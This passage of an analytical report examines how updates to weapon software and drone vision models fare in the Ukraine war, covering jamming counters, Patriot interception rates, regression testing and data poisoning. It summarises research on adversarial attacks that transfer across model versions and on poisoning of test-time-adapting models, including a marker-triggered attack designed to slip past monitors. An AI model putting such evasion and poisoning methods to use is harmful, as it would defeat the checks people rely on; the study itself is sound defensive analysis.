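The improvement therefore seems to have lasted about two months. This case comes closest to a full record of counter, update and new counter, but the Post gives no hit rate for the weeks just before or just after the May delivery, only that it was above 60% for much of the year. Tactics may also have affected the result. Ukrainian forces sometimes use drones to destroy known jammers before firing GPS-guided rockets, and doing the same before a bombing raid would raise the hit rate without any change to the bomb.

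### Patriot and the modified Iskander

By 2025, Russia had reportedly modified the Iskander-M, a ground-launched ballistic missile, and the air-launched Kinzhal, both of which Ukraine defends against with the American Patriot air-defence system. The modified missiles flew a normal path and then veered off or dived steeply. Kyiv Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russia's ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6% in September.

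TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency also linked Patriot's difficulties to missiles that change course. Euromaidan Press, citing another outlet, reported a Ukrainian air force spokesman as saying that such flight paths make it harder for Patriot's software to calculate where to intercept, and that the modified missiles carry radar decoys. According to Forces News' *Patriot-proof*, Patriot's algorithms tune it to each kind of weapon. If so, some of that tuning would become outdated when a missile behaves in new ways.

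These accounts suggest that one update nearly defeated Patriot. The longer record in RUSI's *Iskander* (2025) makes this much less certain:

| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January until the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The summer interception rate was the exception, and October's was similar to the spring's. Ukraine made 52 of its 67 summer interceptions in six attacks, and in 36 of the 50 attacks it intercepted nothing. The totals also include missiles aimed at places that none of Ukraine's six Patriot batteries protected. Where Patriot was deployed, RUSI found that the rate had been falling since about 2024, well before the 2025 reports of modified missiles.

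A monthly interception rate can depend on very few missiles. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, counted 108 ballistic missiles in October, 240% more than in September, which implies about 32 in September. If the 6% refers to roughly the same missiles, it represents about two interceptions. One more attack like the summer one in which Ukraine shot down all eight missiles would have raised the rate to about 25%. Sources give different rates. The foundation puts the August rate at 44% instead of 37%. It also notes that Ukraine needs enough interceptor missiles to maintain its rate, and American deliveries were slowing at the time.

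RUSI's researchers considered two plausible changes to the Iskander. One is that Russia may be firing it on a steeper path, which would bring it down faster and increase its turning force, since that force grows with the square of speed. A steeper path would also shorten its range, which would fit the recent strikes on training sites within 150 to 200 km of Russian-held territory. However, Patriot's newer interceptors have hit faster missiles in tests, which counts against this explanation.

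The other possibility is that the decoys improved. The researchers had no direct evidence for this, but thought it fitted the reports of a software upgrade better because most missiles can already fly several kinds of path. In either case, new software would be making better use of equipment the missile already had. The American assessment makes it likely that the changes helped Russia, but the fall from 37% to 6% is a poor measure of how much.

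### New radio software, then a cable

Until 2024 Russian jammers brought down large numbers of Ukrainian FPVs by breaking the control link between pilot and drone. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) reports that drones stopped falling out of the sky after Ukrainian units adopted MILELRS and MILBETA, the adapted hobbyist programs, on a large scale in spring 2024. Russian crews then switched to jamming the video signal.

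Russian drones provide a rough comparison. In 2023 a Russian company proposed an encrypted radio link called Kuznechik, but procurement officials mocked it. The army kept using mass-produced drones with badly configured civilian radios, and Ukrainian crews set up their jammers to disarm those drones with false signals. The contrast suggests that the Ukrainian software made a difference, but Schwennesen and colleagues give no loss rates for either army and rely heavily on Ukrainian units and engineers for their account.

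Fibre-optic drones, which spread from March 2024, carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind them, so a radio jammer has nothing to interfere with. The update to the control link had left the video exposed, but this hardware change protected both. Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that these drones are also harder to detect because they transmit no radio signals.

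The cause is much clearer here than in the other cases, because physics explains why jamming fails. But this does not show that more of the drones hit their targets. Ukraine responded with teams that combine sensors and cheap interceptor drones, which bring a drone down however its pilot controls it. Russian units then flew higher, repainted their drones to make them harder to spot, and fitted some with interceptor detectors. Ryan, who travelled as a guest of Ukraine's armed forces, gives no success rates for either side.

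### How often an attack survives retraining

Suppose an opponent captures a drone running version 7 of a vision model and finds a disguise that fools the model. The developers then release version 8. An attack built against one model *transfers* if it also works against another, so this one would transfer if the old disguise still fooled version 8.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested attacks on Magika, a model that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, they changed a few bytes in each file while keeping it working. When they had the exact model, they fooled it about 90% of the time. When they had only a copy trained from a different random starting point, 35% of the altered files still fooled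 the target. If the same rates applied to drones, a disguise that hid nine tanks in ten would hide about one in three after retraining.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can undo much of it. Nasr and colleagues trained several of their own copies of the model and looked for changes that fooled all of them. As they added copies, the success rate against the unseen target approached that of a direct attack. A target with a different network design was harder to fool, though not immune. They eventually designed a defence that keeps some information secret, which Google now uses in Gmail. Against it, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

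Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, studied an owner who has to replace a model each time someone steals it. They expected plain retraining on the same data to produce models with much the same weaknesses. Their method adds a different set of artificial images to each version's training data, so that each version makes different mistakes. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.4% on a standard set of object photographs.

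Attacks built on a single earlier version succeeded against another version 19% of the time on object photographs, 13% on images of skin cancer and 2% on faces. But an attacker who had all seven earlier versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time on the object photographs. Ding and colleagues reduced this to 22.5% with a filter that blocks images resembling attacks on earlier versions.

Retrained models share weaknesses because they solve the same problem with similar data. The 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two simple models trained on different examples to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Their parameters came out much alike, so an altered image that fooled one would probably fool the other. Small updates may change even less. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that attacks made at one stage of a model's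 training kept some of their strength at later stages, because the parameters barely moved in between. A monthly update that adjusts the old model with a little new footage probably keeps more of the old weaknesses than training from scratch would.

Researchers in these experiments could adjust each pixel or byte exactly, while a tank crew has netting and branches, and the drone sees them from changing angles in changing light. A physical disguise may therefore transfer less well to a new model. The experiments also did not train the new model on examples of the attack, but developers in Ukraine can collect and label footage of a disguise. Retraining on that footage should work better against that disguise than these figures suggest, though it may do little against the next one.

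### Defences that adapt during use

A weapon that adjusted itself in flight might avoid some of this, because the opponent would face a slightly different model from the one it had studied. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested a laboratory version of this idea, using nine published methods that defend an image classifier by changing either the image or the model at the moment of use. It measured each method's *robust accuracy*, the share of images the classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered them slightly. The table shows four of the nine.

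| How the defence works | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy in the retest | Same model without the defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the model's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Cleans the image until varied copies get the same answer | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a second network | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
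| Cleans the image by comparing it with others | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

All nine defences did worse than their inventors had reported, and four made the underlying model easier to fool. The method that adds and removes noise did help, but only a model that had no protection before, and several fixed models trained to resist attack scored 60% or more. Running times are relative to the same model without the defence, so even the method that took eight times as long would burden the small computer on an FPV drone.

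The original results were too high largely because the inventors had tested their defences with unsuitable attacks. Some used a standard test program that returns the unaltered image when it cannot find a successful attack, so many of the images they counted as attacked were clean. Croce and colleagues designed or adjusted an attack for each defence and assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked, which is reasonable for a weapon that the opponent regularly captures. An opponent who knows how a system adapts can take the adaptation into account.

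Unsurprisingly, this method gained nothing, because raising the model's confidence in its first answer cannot correct a wrong one. Tent, which adjusts a vision model to make it more certain, has a similar aim, but it changes the model and can change the answer. Most of the nine defences retain nothing from one image or batch to the next, so the retest doesn't show how hard it would be to attack a system that had been learning for a week. Croce and colleagues still thought the approach worth pursuing.

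Ding and colleagues in 2024 and Nasr and colleagues in 2025 have since reported stronger results, using models that do not learn during use. Both defences depend on withholding something from the attacker. Google can do this because Gmail's model stays on Google's computers, but a drone carries its model within the opponent's reach.

### Changeable settings and lasting weaknesses

The results differ mainly because an update can only change what the developers are free to choose. A drone's control link works about as well on one frequency as on another nearby, so developers can abandon a jammed frequency and lose almost nothing. But an update can't stop a drone's motors from producing heat, and its frame still has to be big enough to carry the explosive. The cases above fall between these extremes.

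| What the counter exploits | Example | Can new software change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control frequency | FPVs under trench jammers | Yes, within the radio's range |
| Flight path | Iskander against Patriot | Yes, within the missile's speed and range |
| Reliance on GPS | Excalibur, JDAM | Partly |
| Radio emissions | Starlink terminals | No, as long as the terminal is in use |
| Size, speed and heat | Fibre-optic drones against interceptors | Very little |
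| What makes a tank look like a tank | Vision models | Only partly |

Software can reduce the weakness of relying on GPS but not remove it. The May 2023 update made JDAM better at resisting jamming, but the bomb still depended on a satellite signal that Russian forces could attack again. Ukrainian officials told the Post that Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less susceptible because it has two other ways to navigate, including terrain matching. The American GBU-39, a small guided bomb, hit its target in nearly 90% of drops, partly because its size makes it harder to detect and intercept, according to the Ukrainian assessors. These advantages came from the weapons' original designs.

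A vision model has both kinds of weakness. Some of the features it learns are arbitrary, such as a faint pixel pattern that happened to appear with tanks in its training images, and the method of Ding and colleagues makes these differ between versions. Others, such as the turret and the gun, distinguish a tank from a truck. Any accurate model has to use some of these, so a disguise that hides them is likely to fool the next version too. Developers could add another kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, but that would be a hardware change, and the opponent could try to hide the heat as well.

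Even when changing a setting works, the opponent may just attack another part of the system. When the new software protected the control link, Russian crews jammed the video instead.

### Each update can be captured

A new version is secret only until the opponent gets hold of it. Schwennesen and colleagues report that because so many Ukrainian teams use MILELRS and MILBETA, Russian specialists have recovered the software and worked hard to understand it and use it themselves. Comparing it with an older version could also show them what the Ukrainian developers changed, and so which Russian counters had been working. An opponent can also learn without capturing anything. Ryan reports that Russian units study new Ukrainian interceptors from videos on social media.

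What an opponent learns about vision models can add up, as the 75.2% success rate against the eighth version shows. An army that releases a new model every month and loses drones every day would give the opponent a similar collection of versions. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers trained all eight versions on the same original photographs, while an army would keep adding new footage. But an army also loses the protection that a secret would give a model on a company's server.

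Some updates remain useful after an opponent captures them. Early versions of MILELRS encrypted the control link, and an opponent who reads the program does not learn the key that a particular crew has loaded. Similarly, a jammer crew may know that a radio can use any of several hundred frequencies without knowing which one it will use next. An update that depends on a key or an unpredictable choice can last longer than one that depends on keeping the code secret.

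### The comparison nobody has published

No army appears to have published a weapon's success rate before the opponent introduced a countermeasure, while the countermeasure was working, and after the update, alongside results from a group that kept the old version. Such a test would be fairly simple for FPV drones. A brigade could load the new software onto half of its drones, chosen at random, and fly both halves against the same kinds of target on the same days. It would record the software version and outcome of every flight, marking the outcome as unknown if nobody saw it. Repeating the comparison each week would show how long the advantage lasted, and so how long the opponent took to adapt.

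If an update raised the success rate from 40% to 60%, about 95 flights with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 flights with each. Ukraine's forces fly so many drones that even the larger test is feasible. Some of the data for this comparison may already exist, because drones that a technician missed during the update still fly with the old version. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence collects the footage in DELTA, but it has not said whether it records which software each drone was running.

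## What updates break

Comparing old and new software on randomly chosen drones would show whether an update raised the average success rate, but it could miss new failures if the average still rose.

### Thirty new errors in a better model

Suppose testers run two versions of a vision model on the same 1,000 images. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 920, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Sorting the images by which version got them right might give this result:

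| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrected 50 old errors and made 30 new ones, which researchers call *negative flips*. The number of new errors can't be worked out from the two accuracy figures alone, since a rise from 90% to 92% could involve anywhere from 0 to 80 of them.

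The new errors can also fall mostly on one kind of object. Suppose 50 of the images show ambulances and the old version recognised 48 of them. If 20 of the 30 new errors are on ambulances, the new version recognises at most 30, even if it learns the two that the old one missed. Recognition of ambulances falls from 96% to 60% at best, while the overall score improves.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design twice on ImageNet, changing only the random starting parameters. Both versions scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses balance, replacing one with the other would cause errors on 5.2% of images that the old version got right, with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused new errors of this kind on 3% of images. Training can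 end at many different sets of parameters with nearly the same average error, and each set fails on different images.

Simply retraining a model on the old and new data together improves accuracy but produces many negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). An update can also make a model less resistant to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases where the new model still recognises the original image but is fooled by a slightly altered copy that the old model classified correctly. A drone retrained to see through netting could in this way become vulnerable again to a disguise that an earlier update had dealt with.

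Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising the new model during training when its output differs from the old one's, especially on images the old one got right. In tests by Yan and colleagues, this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the overall error rate barely changed (30.29% to 30.47%). Averaging the answers of several networks cut negative flips to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which is a lot for a small drone's computer.

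The penalty makes successive versions of a model more alike, so a disguise that fooled the old version is more likely to fool the new one. Yan and colleagues had no reason to consider this drawback, but it matters for a weapon. A developer would therefore train the same model differently depending on whether the priority was to surprise the opponent or to keep the crew's trust.

### Forgetting

New errors become much more common when developers train only on new footage. A very crude model might have one parameter, the expected length of a tank, and accept any vehicle within 2 metres of that length. Bare tanks in its training footage look 7 metres long, so it accepts anything from 5 to 9 metres. The opponent then drapes nets over its tanks, which makes them look 10 metres long. If developers train only on the new footage, the parameter moves to 10, the model accepts 8 to 12 metres, and it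 misses every bare tank. Training on both kinds of footage moves the parameter to 8.5, and the model detects both kinds of tank. However, it also accepts a 10-metre civilian lorry that it previously rejected.

A real network has enough parameters to learn both kinds of tank without such a crude compromise, but only if the training data includes both. If it is updated only on footage of netted tanks, it can get worse at recognising bare ones, because nothing in that footage would correct the mistake. Singh and colleagues froze their robots' network to avoid this catastrophic forgetting.

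Keeping the old footage in the training set prevents most forgetting, but an update can still make a model worse at recognising its old classes. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained one model on some of ImageNet's classes and another on those classes plus new ones. The error rate on the original classes rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, and on a set of small photographs it rose from 33.27% to 40.40%. Each class gets less room when the model has more of them to separate, so images near a boundary end up on the wrong side. The paper's method, which trains the model to keep the old classes well separated, brought the ImageNet figure down to 24.68%. Drone updates are likely to add classes, since developers might want the drone to tell fire engines and buses from military trucks.

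Keeping old footage also makes training slower, which lengthens the update cycle. Separate small models avoid part of the problem, because retraining the model for snow doesn't change the one for summer fields. The Avengers team in Ukraine also found small models more accurate. If developers retrain a single model all winter on recent footage alone, they may not notice until the snow melts that it has become less accurate on snow-free ground.

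### Crews that trusted the old version

An update's new errors do more harm when users have learned to rely on the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers checked 150 box-like objects for defects, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead choose a "compute" option, which always gave the correct answer but paid nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as getting every blue square wrong, so a worker who spotted the pattern could accept its advice on everything else.

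Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the remaining errors stayed within the old pattern, for instance only small blue squares, and those workers earned more than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. They did worse than workers whose Marvin was not updated, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

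The way workers were paid makes this result easy to get. A worker who knows the pattern perfectly earns an average of 3.2 cents per object when the model is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when it is 85% accurate. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update is worth 15 cents, which is less than the worker loses by accepting one wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues chose this heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work. It fits a drone attack near civilians, but when the worst outcome is one cheap drone wasted on a decoy, a more accurate model is more likely to improve results overall despite its new errors.

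They also simulated updates to models that predict deaths in hospital, repeat offending and loan defaults. Each time, they trained one model on 200 records and another on 5,000, then measured what share of the old model's correct answers the new one also got right. The lowest share was 40%, for a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, even though the new model was better overall. A monthly update to a drone's vision model would change the training data much less, so the share should be higher.

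Later research has tested whether people notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people used face recognition to find matches for portraits from the American Civil War. For each search, the program picked at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021, without telling the participants, who then guessed whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not.

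The difference between the models was visible on the screen, where the old one returned an average of 378 candidates and the new one 20. But nearly every search used a different portrait, which made comparison hard, and the participants had little time to get used to either model. A crew that flies the same drone every day may notice more. Participants did rate the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using.

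The study did not repeat Bansal's experiment with payments, but it suggests that crews can't be relied on to notice a change themselves. According to earlier research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people may also keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and even a brief notice that the model has changed can help repair trust after a failure. A useful notice to drone crews would describe what got worse, for example that the new version more often loses trucks parked under trees. Mohanty and colleagues mention a Tesla driver whose car swerved towards the central barrier at high speed after a software update in 2023. He took the wheel, but a drone pilot who has lost the video link can't take over.

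### The F-35's software

Few weapons have a public record of what their updates broke. The F-35 fighter does, because the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on it every year. The programme adopted an "agile" approach, in which developers add capabilities through a series of smaller releases. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, compares three recent releases for the jets with older computers:

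| Release | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Time from first test flight to squadrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months |

In February 2024 the test team stopped testing 30R08 because of two critical faults and general instability. During the 2025 reporting year it filed 17 deficiency reports on the release, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the deficiencies were in functions that had worked in earlier versions, and DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

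The developers were also writing software for jets with newer computers. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the report for the previous year, the programme could not fix the software for one type of jet while developing it for the other. To make the new jets stable enough to deliver, it switched off combat functions that the older jets already had. By September 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 158 of the newer jets, and DOT&E counted none of those in American service as combat-capable. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* reported the finding that no new combat capability had reached the force during the year.

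In Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*, the F-35 programme office complained that an earlier DOT&E report listed shortcomings without properly covering the corrective action. DOT&E itself says the most recent test version was more stable. Government auditors, in GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), describe years of cost growth and delay in the modernisation and say the Pentagon is setting up a separate subprogramme to help.

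Testers found these faults before the release reached ordinary squadrons, so the main effect was delay. A jet's software is also far more complicated than a small drone's, and a drone unit can easily discard a bad version. The record shows that a programme can release often and still deliver little if its releases break existing functions faster than developers can repair them.

### CrowdStrike in July 2024

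On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that reached customers almost at once. Its program runs deep inside Windows, where a crash can stop the whole computer. The update was a small data file that described new attack methods. According to the company's later analysis, the file made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected.

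CrowdStrike withdrew the file within about 80 minutes, but computers that could not start could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. No attacker was involved. The company released new versions of its program in stages, but it had treated these data files as routine and sent them to everyone at once. It later promised to stage them too.

Units change data, such as a drone's frequency table or a warplane's mission data file, faster and with fewer checks than they change programs. One wrong entry in a frequency table could stop a whole delivery of drones from connecting to their pilots.

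### Catching a bad update

A *regression suite* is a set of test cases that every new version must pass before release. Developers add a case each time something breaks. For a vision model, the suite should list every image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, as well as comparing the two versions' average accuracy. An analyst can look through thirty such images in a few minutes and might see that twenty are ambulances.

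Like any test, a test suite can miss failures. Even if a model gets 100 out of 100 ambulance images right, its failure rate on ambulances could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n calculation. If developers also train the model on the suite's images, it may memorise them, and its score will then stop predicting how it handles other images.

*Staged release* limits the damage from faults that the suite misses. Suppose a brigade has 2,000 drones that hit their targets 40% of the time. It loads a new version onto 100 of them and will withdraw the version if 27 or fewer hit. If the new version hits only 20% of the time, the brigade will withdraw it about 97% of the time. If the new version is as good as the old one, the brigade will withdraw it by mistake less than 1% of the time.

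This trial would probably miss a rare error. If the new version attacks the wrong kind of vehicle once in 1,000 flights, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 flights will show it. Staging also delays the fix for the other 1,900 drones, and an opponent who captures one of the first hundred can start developing a counter before the rest are updated.

Rollback works best when a device can return to its previous version without outside help, which the crashed Windows computers could not do. A crew can reload a drone on the ground, but a single-use drone that fails in flight is lost. Weapons also differ from office computers in that the old version may no longer work. If a brigade updated its drones' radios because the opponent was jamming the old frequencies, rollback gives it a stable drone that it can't control near the front. It may instead need to repair the new version or send a different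 kind of drone.

### Retraining in days

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has worked on shortening retraining. Its AMMO project for the US Navy concerns the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines and other objects. The project aimed to cut the time needed to update a model from months to days by automating much of the data management, training and deployment.

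Faster retraining does not shorten trials at sea. A model that does well on stored sonar recordings may still mistake a rock for a mine on an unfamiliar seabed or when the vehicle passes at a different angle. A week of trials adds little to six months of retraining, but it makes up most of the update cycle when retraining takes two days. Comparing the old and retrained models on stored recordings can show which kinds of seabed to try first. Minefields change more slowly than jamming at the front, so a navy can often wait for the trials.

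### When writing code is no longer the slow part

Something similar has happened to ordinary code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools. They counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally check before accepting. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. About 90% of the pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

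The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviews filled most of the gap, rising from about 19% to 84% of changes. Human reviews also became thinner, as the share of changes that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss many defects and incidents. They also studied only one company, which sells customer-support software whose faults are easier to notice and repair than those in a drone's flight controller.

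*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review, and that reviewers gave faster approval and less scrutiny to such changes from contributors who did not own the code than to those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

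The Pentagon has responded with rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the rules treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. Under these rules, an army that wants to update its drones every week can use AI tools to write firmware faster, but how fast it can release updates will still depend on how many qualified reviewers it has. Ukrainian workshops, where firmware engineers talk to the pilots, may find faults sooner, but they have few people to spare for checking each other's code.

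### Many versions at once

Frequent updates leave a force with several versions in use. If developers release a new version every two weeks and drones spend up to three months in storage, crews may be flying six or seven versions at a time. Two drones from the same crate can then look identical but behave differently, and a crew's experience with one may mislead it about the other.

Updating components separately multiplies the number of combinations to test. Five versions of the radio firmware, four vision models and three versions of the flight controller can produce 60 different configurations. Testing each for a week would take one test range more than a year. Testers can skip some combinations, because a change of radio frequency rarely affects how a model recognises trucks. But a change to the flight controller can alter the camera's view of the target.

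Even a well-funded force struggles to keep all its units on the same software version. The F-35 programme began installing a new release of its maintenance software in June 2024 and expected the last units to receive it between July and November 2025. It planned six-monthly updates for the replacement system. If each of those took as long to roll out, units would always be on different versions.

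One remedy is to support only two versions and require units to reload or retire anything older. This makes testing manageable, but each deadline creates a lot of work for technicians, and a unit cut off by fighting may have to choose between flying an unsupported drone and flying none. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends Bansal's idea by fitting updates to individual users. This could preserve a crew's trust, but training a separate model for each crew would leave the force with almost as many versions to support as it has crews.

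### The missing failure rate

No army appears to publish how often updates to its combat drones cause failures. To work this out, an army would need to know how many updates its units installed, how many they withdrew, and how many drones they lost because of new software rather than jamming, weather or pilot error.

The F-35's reliability record is incomplete even though the aircraft usually returns from its missions. Pilots sometimes have to restart its mission systems in flight, which could be very dangerous in combat. According to DOT&E, the reliability figures understate the problem because the maintenance system can't record these restarts automatically and pilots often don't report them. DOT&E has asked for automatic recording.

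Attack drones leave less evidence of whether an update caused a failure. If the video freezes 300 metres from a truck, the footage looks much the same whether a jammer or the previous night's firmware caused the freeze. Units could still count the versions that failed ground tests or that they withdrew within a week. They would have good reason to keep the count secret, because an opponent could learn from it when their drones are least reliable.

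## What an opponent can teach a system that learns in the field

When a system learns during use, the opponent supplies some of its training data and can choose that data to teach it the wrong thing. Researchers call this *data poisoning*. It is deliberate, whereas a developer who releases a bad update usually does so by accident.

Retraining has a milder form of the same weakness, because the opponent's decoys also appear in the footage that developers collect. But an analyst labels that footage, and the new version has to pass tests before any drone carries it. When a system learns in the field, "no curator selects training examples", as Singh and colleagues put it, and the changed model goes straight into use, often on the same images it learned from.

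### A decoy that works after its removal

Suppose a reconnaissance drone keeps a score for how often objects shaped like a certain howitzer turn out to be real. It circles each one, looks for heat and wheel tracks, and corrects the score by the rule that the four-channel radio used, with a smaller factor:

new score = old score + 0.1 × (result − old score)

A drone can keep a score for the howitzer shape and update it with a result of 1 for each real howitzer and 0 for each fake. The score starts at 0.9, and the drone stops reporting the shape when the score falls below 0.5. If an opponent sets out wooden copies, six in a row lower the score to 0.48, and the opponent can then bring in real howitzers that the drone will not report.

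All six lessons were correct, because every object was a fake. A decoy normally wastes the attacker's time or ammunition only while it is in the field, but these continue to affect the system after the opponent removes them. An analyst with the same footage would probably have labelled the objects as decoys and kept the howitzer on the target list.

With a factor of 0.02, the opponent would need 30 decoys instead of six, but the drone would take about five times as long to detect a genuine change, such as the opponent permanently replacing its howitzers with decoys. Most defences against poisoning involve a similar trade-off.

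### How a few images can mislead a whole batch

Tent and similar methods rescale the numbers inside a vision model using averages from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in that batch.

Suppose one of those numbers averages 5 over 200 ordinary images, with a spread of 2. A tank scores 7, one spread above the average, and later layers use that difference to recognise it. If ten of the 200 images score 45 instead, the average rises to 7 and the tank's score becomes exactly average, even though its image has not changed.

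Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed on real networks that an attacker can mislead a model that adapts to incoming data by poisoning some of that data. They tried to make the model give one image in a batch of 200 a particular wrong label by changing only other images. On ImageNet-C, a collection of degraded photographs, ten poisoned images (5% of the batch) succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials against each of the six adaptation methods tested. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar collection of small pictures in ten classes, they needed 40 poisoned images (20%) to succeed in at least about 83% of trials. They could also raise errors across the whole batch. With 20 poisoned images, the error rate of Tent, one of the six methods, rose from 45% to 75% on the untouched ImageNet-C photographs.

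These attackers knew the model's current parameters and could see every other image in the batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, thought this unrealistic. Their attacker had the model as first released and the answers to its own images, but could not see anyone else's images or the parameters as they changed. The table shows error rates on the untouched CIFAR-10-C images under whichever of the paper's two attacks did more damage.

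| Method | No attack | Attacker supplies 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Tent | 20% | 39% | 62% | 74% |
| EATA, which learns only from images it finds reliable | 18% | 22% | 28% | 45% |
| SAR, which also filters out doubtful images | 19% | 20% | 21% | 27% |

Without an attacker, Tent made fewer than half as many errors as the frozen model. It lost most of that gain when an attacker supplied a tenth of the images, and it did worse than the frozen model when the attacker supplied a fifth. The more careful methods held up much better. Two others, which average their changes over many steps, had error rates at most three percentage points higher even when the attacker supplied half the images. Su and colleagues concluded that earlier work had probably overstated the risk.

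A later paper, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), describes a less visible attack. It makes adapting models misread only images that carry a chosen marker, such as a patterned patch, while the rest of the output stays close to normal. A monitor that watches for a sudden excess of one label would probably miss this. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of marked images when the attacker supplied half of each batch. Success averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it mostly stayed near 10%.

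This second result is more worrying for a weapon. An opponent gains little from making a drone worse at everything, because the crew would notice and stop using it. A patch that hides only air-defence launchers could go unnoticed for much longer.

### How much of the data an opponent would control

A drone over ground that the opponent holds sees mostly what the opponent has put or left there, whereas an attacker's images on a public web service are mixed with everyone else's. At 30 frames a second, a camera fills a batch of 200 images in under seven seconds, so a decoy that stays in view for one second appears in 15% of the batch. The 10% and 20% columns of the table are therefore plausible for a drone, and 50% is possible if it circles.

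An opponent in the field is much less likely to achieve the precision of these attacks. In all three papers, the researchers altered digital files, and Su and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that a patch on a real object could serve as the marker, but in their tests they added it to the image by computer. An opponent making decoys from plywood and paint cannot control how they look from 300 metres in haze, and a decoy fills only a small part of the frame. The opponent can get the starting model from a captured drone, but would have to guess the drone's answers from its behaviour.

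Weather offers some cover for poisoned images. Wu and colleagues disguised theirs as snow or fog among photographs with the same weather, and 20 of them in a batch still succeeded in 64% to 84% of trials. An opponent in the field cannot control where snowflakes fall, so the laboratory success rates are best read as what an unusually capable attacker could reach. The wooden howitzers do not require such precision.

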